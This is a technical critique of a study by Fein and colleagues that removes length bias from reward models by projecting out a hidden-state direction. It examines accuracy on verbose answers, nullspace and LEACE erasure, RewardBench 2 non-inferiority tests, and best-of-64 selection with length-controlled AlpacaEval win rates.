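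The gap is informative only alongside the accuracies, because a reward model that assigned scores at random would also have a gap of zero. Fein and colleagues therefore require a correction to maintain concise accuracy as well as close the gap, but DeBERTa was already at chance and had almost no accuracy to lose.

### The missing verbose incorrect answer

Only the correct answers have verbose versions, so the experiment has no comparison in which the incorrect answer is the longer one, which is where a reward model that favours length does most harm. It therefore measures what DeBERTa loses from the projection but not what it might gain. The newer models' penalty on verbosity hurts when the correct answer is long and would help when the incorrect answer is long, so for them the experiment omits the cases where the projection might do harm.

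A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the difference between the correct and incorrect rewards follows a normal distribution, and that lengthening an answer shifts its reward by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, an accuracy of 81.2% puts the average difference 0.885 standard deviations above zero, and 56.2% puts it 0.156 above. Lengthening the correct answer thus costs 0.729 standard deviations. Lengthening the incorrect answer instead would raise the difference to 1.614, for an accuracy of about 95%. The same steps give the other estimates:

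| Reward model | Verbose correct vs. incorrect (measured) | Concise correct vs. verbose incorrect (estimated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, before | 56.2% | 95% | 75% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, after | 75.5% | 87% | 81% |
| DeBERTa, before | 83.7% | 16% | 50% |
| DeBERTa, after | 46.6% | 45% | 46% |

Under these assumptions, AllenAI-Llama-8B gains about 6 points across the two kinds of comparison, well below its 19-point gain on verbose correct answers alone. DeBERTa loses about 4 points instead of 37 and stays close to chance throughout. The assumptions may be wrong, particularly the assumption that scores shift equally for right and wrong answers, but the calculation shows how much the measured gains and losses depend on which answer is long.

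A verbose incorrect answer would also help to distinguish a penalty on verbosity from difficulty in checking long solutions. A reward model that cannot reliably follow an argument over 477 words would score verbose answers more noisily, so its accuracy on them would fall even if it did not penalize length. Comparing a correct verbose answer with an incorrect one would reveal this difficulty. The crossed design of *RM-Bench* includes comparisons between answers of similar length as well as between concise and verbose answers.

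### What else the rewrite changes

The probe is computed from the difference between the concise and verbose answers, and the test measures the effect of that same difference. If the rewrite consistently changes anything besides length, that change is also part of the probe, and removing it could shrink the gap too. The result shows that much of the rewrite's effect on the reward depends on one direction, but not that this direction represents length, so tests on other data, such as RewardBench 2, matter more.

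It is also unclear how many of the test questions had been used to build the probe. For a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Fein and colleagues describe a probe set of 500 questions and a separate test set of 7,468. They don't say whether they used the same split for the concise and verbose answers, or how many questions they used in this experiment.

They describe the experiment as varying information density, and here define length bias as an undesirable preference for information density over correctness. The verbose answers contain more explanation, but they also spread a short calculation over nearly three times as many words. A reward model could score them lower for repetition, a lecturing tone or length itself, and the accuracies would look the same whichever the reason.

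A language model told to change one feature of a text tends to change others as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RATE*. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change whether it began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made the reward model appear to dislike texts that begin with a vowel, although the first letter should have no effect.

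Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice, with the second rewrite reversing the requested change, and compare the two rewrites. Both have passed through the rewriting model, so its habits cancel on average. With this correction, the estimated effect of the first letter stayed near zero however many typos they added. For leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the estimate from a plain comparison of long and short responses. A reward model designed to remove several biases, including length bias, had improved less on length than it first appeared, and may have begun to penalize complexity.

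In the GSM8K experiment, the concise and incorrect answers are both original solutions, and only the verbose answer is a rewrite. Any side effect of rewriting, such as a change in layout, therefore affects only the verbose answers. Rewriting these answers to be short again and scoring the results would show how much such side effects change the scores. This test would not separate length from thoroughness, though, because the original instruction was to increase both, and the second rewrite would undo both.

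The rewriting model may also have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions for correctness but report no such check on the verbose versions, and an 8-billion-parameter model could easily make an error when adding detail to every step. A reward model should score a faulty rewrite below a correct original. Such mistakes probably explain only part of the penalty, though. Skywork-Qwen-8B has the highest concise accuracy of the five models and should be among the best at detecting mistakes, yet its accuracy falls less on verbose answers (13.9 points) than AllenAI-Llama-8B's does (25.0 points).

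## Is length stored along a single direction?

The projection deletes one direction from each hidden state. If a reward model also stores length along other directions, length can still affect the reward afterward. Fein and colleagues tested for this by training a classifier to separate long answers from short ones, deleting the direction it relied on, and training a second classifier on what was left. The second classifier did hardly better than chance for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but still did fairly well for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. These results are only indirect evidence about the projection, because the classifier's direction is generally not the difference of means that the projection deletes.

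### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure, called iterative nullspace projection. A linear classifier scores each vector $h$ as $w_1 \cdot h$ plus a constant. Projecting every vector onto the nullspace of $w_1$, the set of vectors perpendicular to it, makes this score the same for all of them. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors may still predict the label using another direction, $w_2$. The procedure then removes $w_2$ and repeats until no new classifier predicts the label better than always guessing the more common one.

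"Null It Out" found that one round of projection was far from enough to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was still 54.4% after 10 rounds and fell to 49.3%, about chance, after 35. The paper concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender in these vectors.

Fein and colleagues measure what a classifier can separate by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For length, it is the probability that a randomly chosen long answer gets a higher classifier score $s$ than a randomly chosen short one, with ties counting half:

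$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{long}} > s_{\text{short}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{long}} = s_{\text{short}}).$$

If two long answers score 3 and 1 and two short ones score 2 and 0, the long answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5.

### Length before and after one removal

Fein and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, on the final-layer hidden states of each reward model. They report the AUC before and after removing one direction. Because AUC changes very little near 1, the last two columns show it converted into the gap between the average scores of long and short answers, in standard deviations. This assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

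| Reward model | AUC before | AUC after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 | 3.8 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 | over 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 | over 4.6 | 1.0 |
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B clearly support a single direction, and those for Skywork-Llama-8B come close. Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Qwen-0.6B a partial exception and suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions. Skywork-Qwen-8B and DeBERTa also keep a noticeable part of their original gap after that direction is removed. DeBERTa keeps more than a quarter, the largest share of any model. Still, one direction accounted for most of the gap in all five models.

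Removing one direction usually leaves more information about length than about the other two biases that Fein and colleagues corrected by projection. After one removal, the AUC for expressions of uncertainty and for answer position was between 0.511 and 0.561 in every model. Four of the five length results were above 0.561.

The paper doesn't specify whether the classifiers were scored on new answers or on their training data. New answers seem more likely, because a drop from 0.996 to 0.509 would be hard to explain on training data. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can usually separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, and removing one direction would barely change that. But a low AUC on new answers can also mean that the second classifier had too few training examples to find the length information that remained.

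### Equal averages and linear classifiers

Suppose every group makes up a positive share of the data. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor then achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same mean vector.

Equal means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, the average loss over the long answers is at least the loss at their average score, and the same is true of the short answers. If both groups have the same mean hidden state, a linear predictor gives them the same average score. Predicting that score for every answer therefore gives an average loss no higher than the linear predictor's.

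To see why equal means are also necessary, start a logistic regression at the best constant prediction. With $q$ the share of long answers, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$-q(1-q)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

If the means differ, a small step along their difference lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best predictor.

The difference-of-means projection makes the two groups' averages equal on the answers used to fit the probe, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction on those answers. Removing a classifier's direction can leave the averages unequal. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments on gender in word vectors and found that a single difference-of-means projection removed linear separability, while iterative nullspace projection needed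 10 to 15 rounds. They attributed the difference to the classifier, a support vector machine, which sets its direction mainly by the points near the boundary between the groups and ignores most of the others.

The number of rounds is therefore a poor count of the directions that carry a concept. The AUC of 0.770 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is also limited as evidence, because it was measured after removing a logistic regression's direction, not after the difference-of-means projection that Fein and colleagues use to correct rewards. That projection might leave less information about length. Testing it on the answers used to fit the probe would be uninformative, because the projection makes the class means equal on those answers. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic regression fitted to data with equal means gives every example the same score, so its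 AUC is exactly 0.5 by construction. A useful test would apply the projection and then train and test a new classifier on other answers, but Fein and colleagues don't report one.

The theorem also covers only the two groups used to fit the probe, long and short answers. Suppose the average hidden state is (0, 0) for short answers, (1, 1) for medium ones and (2, 0) for long ones. The difference between long and short lies along the first axis. Deleting that axis leaves short and long answers at (0, 0) but medium ones at (0, 1), so the reward head could still favour medium length. Removing the differences between three group averages can require deleting two directions. This could matter for reward models because Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose with length among short responses and levelled off among longer ones.

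### A less destructive way to equalize the averages

Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two groups with difference of means $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

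Like the ordinary projection, LEACE moves each hidden state along the difference of means, $\delta$, but it moves them by different amounts. The ordinary projection uses the coordinate along $\delta$, which also varies for reasons unrelated to length. LEACE gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary widely, so it estimates length more precisely and disturbs other information less.

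When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of language models, LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method that is equivalent to difference-of-means projection when there are only two groups. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Deleting 18 grammatical categories at every layer is a much more drastic edit than deleting one length direction before the reward head, so LEACE's advantage would probably be smaller in reward models. Fein and colleagues did not try LEACE.

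### Limits of equal averages

If long and short answers have the same mean hidden state, a logistic regression would find no length signal, but the reward head could still rank long answers above short ones. Suppose four long answers have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four short answers each have a reward of 0. Both groups average 0, but the long answer has the higher reward in 75% of long-short pairs. The theorem limits how well a linear score can predict length under a convex loss, while best-of-N selection depends on the order of the rewards.

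Groups with equal means can also differ in spread or shape, which nonlinear classifiers can detect. After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection, a small neural network still recovered the gender of words with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found 81.6% after their projection. A linear reward head can't turn these remaining differences into a difference in average reward, but a difference in spread can still affect which answer is selected. Suppose 32 of 64 candidate answers are long and 32 are short, and rewards in both groups are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for long answers and 1 for short ones. The best long answer will score about 4.1 on average and the best short one about 2.1, so the highest-scoring answer will usually be long.

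Even the averages for long and short answers may differ on new data. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their method assumes that training data and later data come from the same distribution. They add that a concept can be undetectable in a whole dataset but detectable within part of it, such as gender among the biographies of nurses. Similarly, the projection could equalize the averages over all mathematics questions but leave long answers distinguishable on the harder ones.

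He and colleagues proved a related result that applies when length and quality go together. Suppose good answers have the mean hidden state $m_1$ and poor ones $m_0$, and that length makes no difference to the mean among answers of equal quality. If a share $\pi_L$ of the long answers and $\pi_S$ of the short ones are good, then

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = (\pi_L - \pi_S)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

The supposed length direction is then purely a quality direction, and deleting it erases the difference between the averages of good and poor answers. In general, if length and quality are associated, any transformation that gives long and short answers the same average, both overall and within each level of quality, also gives good and poor answers the same average. This is mainly a problem for the AlpacaEval probe, since the mathematics probe compares only answers that are meant to be correct.

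### Presence and use

A reward model can represent length without using it, so a high AUC for length doesn't show that the reward depends on length. On mathematics answers, DeBERTa has the lowest AUC for length before any removal, 0.837, but the largest accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers, 34.2 points. Skywork-Llama-8B separates the two groups almost perfectly but has the smallest gap, 7.5 points. The amount of length information left after one removal is also a poor guide to how well the correction works. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B retains the most, yet the projection cut its accuracy gap from 11.8 to 3.0 points. Skywork-Llama-8B retains much less, but its gap fell only from 7.5 to 5.5 points.

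Belrose and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT, a text encoder. Erasing part-of-speech information damaged its predictions most at layer 11, although linear classifiers detect parts of speech best at earlier layers. Rewards change when Fein and colleagues remove a length direction, which is the stronger evidence that the direction matters.

### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues divide reward model biases by whether linear removal works. They classify length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases. The high-complexity biases are sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's suggestion, and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The effects of the projection support this division better than the AUC results, which they offer as independent evidence for it.

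One removal lowered the AUC for style from between 0.659 and 0.850 to between 0.534 and 0.621. By this measure, it worked better on style than on length in both Qwen-based models. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear correction can't work for style because style is entangled with content and varies by prompt, but they don't report trying one.

The sycophancy classifier had a different task. It had to distinguish answers that agree with a user who is wrong from answers that agree with a user who is right, and its AUC was only 0.491 to 0.771 even before any removal. This low AUC means that harmful and helpful agreement look alike in the hidden state. Agreement itself may still have a clear direction, but removing it would affect both kinds.

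The projection results fit this explanation. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had answered incorrectly on its own, removing the agreement direction cut its acceptance of correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6%. On questions it had answered correctly, removing the direction raised its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On the other three datasets, acceptance of correct suggestions fell by 43 to 58 points, while acceptance of wrong ones fell by 3 to 14.

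The matching test for length would compare answers that are long because the question needs it with answers that are long because of padding. If the hidden state did not distinguish them, removing the length direction would also remove reward that some long answers deserve, and length would look much more like sycophancy. The mathematics data can't be used for this test because every long answer in it expands a short one that was already sufficient. HARVE, which removes a subspace of several directions, would have the same problem if useful and useless length shared that subspace.

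## Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 after the projection

If the projection removed useful information along with length, a reward model would become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Fein and colleagues tested for this on RewardBench 2, using the length probe they had built from mathematics answers, and no model lost more than 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. The benchmark also shows how the probe changes the relation between reward and length on texts that have little to do with school mathematics. That result is clear for DeBERTa but much harder to interpret for the newer models.

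### What the benchmark measures

Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts for RewardBench 2, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. A reward model gets the prompt right if it gives the good response the highest score, so random scoring would be right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | The good response |
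|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | answers the question that the user asked |
| Factuality | 475 | contains no factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | declines a request that the bad responses fulfil |
| Math | 183 | reaches the correct result |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several right answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

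The Ties subset has its own scoring rule. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right answers' scores.

A preference for length could help or hurt accuracy, depending on the domain. In a Safety example about building a homemade tattoo gun, the good response is a brief refusal and the bad ones are step-by-step guides, so a reward model that favoured length would tend to choose a bad one. For precise instruction following, the same language model writes all four responses to a prompt, which keeps their general quality similar.

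Malik and colleagues average the six domains with equal weight, which gives Skywork-Llama-8B 84.1%. Fein and colleagues report 89.4% for the same model, probably because they calculated the share of all prompts ranked correctly. Weighting the five domains other than Ties by their number of prompts changes the official results to 89.2% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 85.1% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 78.8% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, all within about a point of Fein and colleagues' figures.

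Focus, Factuality and Safety make up about 80% of the score under that weighting. Precise instruction following, the hardest domain for these three models, makes up only 9%. If a model lost 5 points there, its total would fall by less than half a point.

### Accuracy before and after the projection

| Reward model | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.2% | −2.2 |
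| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.0% | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 77.9% | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.5% | +0.1 |
| Mean | 70.1% | 69.3% | −0.8 |

DeBERTa's result is little evidence of whether the projection damages accuracy, because the model had no measurable accuracy above chance to lose. Random guessing on 1,865 prompts would usually score within 2 points of 25%, so DeBERTa did no better than chance before or after the projection. The same was true on the concise mathematics answers.

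The four working models lost 0.65 points on average. Most of that loss came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which got about 35 more prompts wrong than before. This model had also penalized verbosity most on mathematics and gained most from the projection on the controlled pairs there.

When Fein and colleagues projected out their probes for answer position, uncertainty and stated confidence as well as length, no model's accuracy was more than 0.9 points lower than with the length projection alone.

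### The non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed. Failing to reject that assumption is weak evidence of safety, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real loss. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that accuracy fell by at least some margin $\delta$ and rejects this only if the data point clearly to a smaller loss. If $\bar d$ is the average change over the same prompts before and after, and $\mathrm{SE}$ is its standard error, the test statistic is

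$$t = \frac{\bar d + \delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

Fein and colleagues set $\delta$ at 5 percentage points. All five models passed at the 5% level, and the mean across models passed with $p < 0.001$.

A model can pass the test even if its accuracy fell. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, $\bar d + \delta$ is $-1.9 + 5 = 3.1$ points. Fein and colleagues mark the result as significant at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level, so the standard error is between about 1.0 and 1.3 points. The data are compatible with a true loss of 3.5 to 4 points, but also with almost no loss.

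They chose the margin to match the differences among leading reward models. About 5 points separated the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and about 8 separated the top ten. But that spread reflects how much developers can gain by choosing well, so they would want to avoid a loss of that size. In the table Malik and colleagues published, losing 5 points would move Skywork-Llama-8B from first place to fifth. Based on the accuracies Fein and colleagues report, its error rate would rise from 10.6% to 15.6%, an increase of nearly half. DeBERTa, which scores 1.4 points above chance, could drop to chance and still be within the margin.

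The test therefore rules out a collapse in accuracy, but not a smaller loss that would still matter to a developer. The measured changes are more informative than the test result. Accuracy barely changed for the three Skywork models, but AllenAI-Llama-8B would clearly fail a test with a 2-point margin.

How reassuring stable accuracy is also depends on how the reward model will be used. Across the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. The scores were much less closely related to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues started with a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training it with a reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised the average only to 54.5, while training it with one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. They attribute such reversals mainly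 to the reward model's starting point. They had built the lower-scoring reward model from the same language model that they were training, and the higher-scoring one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that accuracy on a fixed benchmark is not enough to show that a bias correction worked.

### Reward and length after the projection

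Fein and colleagues also measured Spearman's correlation between reward and response length over the whole benchmark. This compares the ranking of responses by reward with their ranking by length. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 (0.597 to 0.624) | 0.067 (0.047 to 0.087) |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 (0.350 to 0.389) | 0.441 (0.423 to 0.460) |
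| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 (0.447 to 0.482) | 0.496 (0.479 to 0.513) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 (0.247 to 0.289) | 0.305 (0.256 to 0.298) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 (0.275 to 0.316) | 0.305 (0.284 to 0.326) |

DeBERTa's length correlation almost disappeared after the projection. This is good evidence that its length direction is not specific to mathematics, because the probe was trained only on padded solutions to school math problems and still worked on factual questions, refusals and general requests.

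The correlations of the newer models rose instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the only one of them whose intervals before and after the projection are clearly apart. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the printed value after the projection, 0.305, is outside the printed interval, so at least one of them is wrong. Skywork-Qwen-8B has the same value, which suggests a copying error. If the right value is the middle of the interval, 0.277, the correlation hardly changed from 0.267. Fein and colleagues use the printed rise, from 0.267 to 0.305, as their example of how the probe affects newer models.

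They interpret the rises as a sign that the projection undoes overcorrection. On mathematics, the newer models penalized verbosity, so removing the penalty should raise the rewards of long responses and make the correlation between length and reward more positive. The rewards do change in this direction. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the changes are minor for responses up to about 2,000 characters and reach 20% of the reward for long responses.

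However, all four correlations were positive before the projection. By this measure alone, the newer models already favoured long responses, and the projection made them favour length more. The interpretation can only be right if the models penalised length despite the positive correlations.

Removing a reward model's penalty for length can make its rewards rise faster with length. Suppose every extra 100 words add enough useful content to raise the reward by 3 points, but the model deducts 1 point for the length itself. The reward then rises by 2 points per 100 words, or by 3 once the deduction is removed. Longer responses are often more useful on some tasks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) has more short responses among its rejected responses than among its chosen ones, but cautions that this need not reflect a bias towards verbosity, since detail matters in long-form writing. Differences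 between prompts can also raise the pooled correlation between length and reward.

But an undeserved bonus for length would produce the same rise, and the other results give only limited support to the idea that the projection corrected a length penalty. If such a penalty had been causing errors on RewardBench 2, removing it should have improved accuracy, but accuracy stayed flat or fell, and the model with the clearest rise in correlation lost 1.9 points. The rises also don't match the size of the penalties on mathematics. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the second-largest penalty on mathematics, but its correlation hardly changed on RewardBench 2.

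The evidence for a hidden penalty on everyday prompts is strongest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval was slightly negative before any correction. The three Skywork models show no sign of such a penalty, because their correlations were also positive on AlpacaEval.

RewardBench 2 could provide a better test. Most of its prompts come with three bad responses, and measuring the correlation between reward and length among those three would hold the prompt fixed and exclude correct answers. If a reward model penalizes length, this correlation should be negative before the projection and closer to zero afterwards. Fein and colleagues report only pooled figures for this benchmark.

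### A smaller gap between good and bad responses

Accuracy depends only on which response scores highest, so it does not reflect changes in the gaps between scores. Fein and colleagues therefore also measured the average reward of good and bad responses. Reward scales differ widely between models, so only relative changes are comparable across them.

| Reward model | Good, before | Good, after | Bad, before | Bad, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
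|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.34 | −2.40 | −2.15 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 8.99 | 8.99 | −1.70 | −1.08 | 10.68 | 10.07 |

The gap shrank by 11% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 6% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and 2% to 4% for the other two Skywork models. DeBERTa had practically no gap at any point.

Fein and colleagues consider the narrowing consistent with the removal of spurious correlations that had pushed some rewards too high or too low. The gap would also narrow if the projection removed part of what distinguished good responses from bad ones. In both models in the table, most or all of the narrowing came from higher rewards for bad responses. If many of these are long, as in the tattoo gun example, a length penalty would have helped the model reject them, and removing it would raise their scores. The projection could then work as intended and still discard a cue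 that was useful on this benchmark. The lower accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B fits this explanation, while the unchanged accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-8B is compatible with both explanations.

For best-of-N selection, the size of the gap is irrelevant as long as the order stays the same. It matters in reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, where the best possible language model under the objective is

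$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so smaller rewards act like a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the starting model produces two responses equally often, a reward difference of 2.81 makes the optimized model produce the higher-reward response about 17 times as often as the other. A difference of 2.49 lowers that ratio to about 12. Lowering $\beta$ by 11% would restore the original ratio for this pair, but not for pairs whose reward difference changed by a different proportion.

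Removing the position probe from Skywork-Qwen-8B narrowed its average gap by 35%, from 10.68 to 6.94, but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 85.4% to 85.3%. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of rewards before and after any correction.

Scale can also affect training speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model, however accurate, slows down reinforcement learning if its rewards vary little among the language model's responses. A gap that is 6% or 11% narrower on RewardBench 2 is only weak evidence of a slightly smaller variance, because the benchmark's responses come from many models and people, not from the language model in training.

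## Best-of-64 selection and length-controlled win rates

Fein and colleagues also tested the projection in best-of-N selection, with 64 responses to each prompt. On everyday instructions, the projection improved the responses chosen by four of the five reward models but worsened those chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B. These results depend on a language model's judgments and a regression that adjusts them for length. On school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, the projection improved DeBERTa's accuracy but made almost no difference to that of the four newer models.

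### How the length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions similar to those people typed into the demo website of Alpaca, an early chat model. Two systems respond to each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the first system's response is better. The first system's win rate is the average of these probabilities. On the public leaderboard, every system is compared with GPT-4 Turbo.

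Long responses do well with this judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible, the win rate was 22.9%. They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both systems' responses were equally long, and estimated it with a logistic regression. For a system $m$, an opponent $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the response from $m$:

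$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta_x$ is the length of $m$'s response minus the length of $b$'s, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences over all instructions. The model term measures how much better the judge finds $m$ overall, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the opponent, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows the two systems to respond differently to difficulty. Because tanh levels off, lengthening a response that is already much longer than the other hardly changes the prediction.

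The length-controlled win rate is what the regression predicts when $\Delta_x$ is zero for every one of the $n$ instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose that $\phi_{m,b} = 1$ and that the model and instruction terms are zero, so the systems are equally good. A response that is one standard deviation longer than the other adds tanh(1) = 0.76 to the log odds and wins 68% of the time. At two standard deviations, it wins only slightly more often, 72% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 50% of the time. As with an ordinary win rate, the formula gives a system 50% against itself, and swapping the two systems turns 60% into 40%.

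Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all systems on the leaderboard together, and then fitted the other coefficients for each system separately. They also added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ to guard against cheating. A developer could cut a system's poor responses to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's responses, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate from 25.9% to 12.2%, which was still above the ordinary rate.

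The adjustment works well for ordinary systems. The length-controlled win rates of the detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo were 51.6% and 41.9%, much closer together than the unadjusted rates. Across 38 systems, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

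### One length effect for all prompts

For each pair of systems, the regression fits a single $\phi_{m,b}$ across all instructions. If length helps on some prompts and hurts on others, this coefficient can only reflect the average effect.

Suppose the judge favours longer responses on half the prompts and shorter ones on the other half, and all responses are otherwise equally good. A system that picks responses one standard deviation longer on the first half and one standard deviation shorter on the second wins with 68% probability on every prompt. Because it wins as often with shorter responses as with longer ones, the regression finds no effect of length, sets $\phi_{m,b}$ to zero and attributes the whole advantage to the model term. The length-controlled win rate is then 68%, although the system would win only 50% of the time at equal length.

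A length-controlled win rate that rewards a system for matching its length to the prompt no longer measures what it was designed to measure, even if a reader might think the system deserves that credit. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that an adjustment learned across all examples may not hold for best-of-N selection, where the effect of length can vary with the instruction and the set of candidates.

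Equal length may also be the wrong standard for some prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that length sways judges mainly through the information in a response. If so, setting the length term to zero removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. They proposed another adjustment to win rates, AdapAlpaca, to judge content quality without interference from length. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison among their simplifying assumptions and add that their method doesn't address the other faults of language-model judges.

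### Results on everyday instructions

Fein and colleagues split AlpacaEval's 805 instructions into 293 for building the AlpacaEval probe and 512 for testing. The probe separates the longest from the shortest of 64 responses that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated for each instruction. For each test instruction, they selected the response each reward model scored highest among the 64 candidates, once with the original scores and once after the projection. The win rates below compare the corrected selections with the original ones, so 50% means no change in quality.

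| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | 54.42% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | 51.76% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | 51.69% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | 51.48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.23% |

All five correlations moved toward zero, and their mean absolute value fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The projection almost eliminated the correlation for DeBERTa, roughly halved it for the two Qwen-based models, and reduced it by about a third for Skywork-Llama-8B. The projection also helped Skywork-Llama-8B less than any other model except DeBERTa on the controlled mathematics pairs.

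The average win rate is 51.1%, but most of the gain over 50% comes from DeBERTa, which developers are unlikely to use today. The average for the four current reward models is 50.3%, because AllenAI-Llama-8B's larger loss nearly cancels the small gains of the three Skywork models.

The gains may be less small than they look, since both picks come from the same 64 candidates. Whenever the projection leaves the top response unchanged, the comparison is a tie and pulls the win rate toward 50%. If the picks differ on a share $d$ of the prompts and the corrected pick wins a share $v$ of those, the overall win rate is

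$$50\% + d\,(v - 50\%).$$

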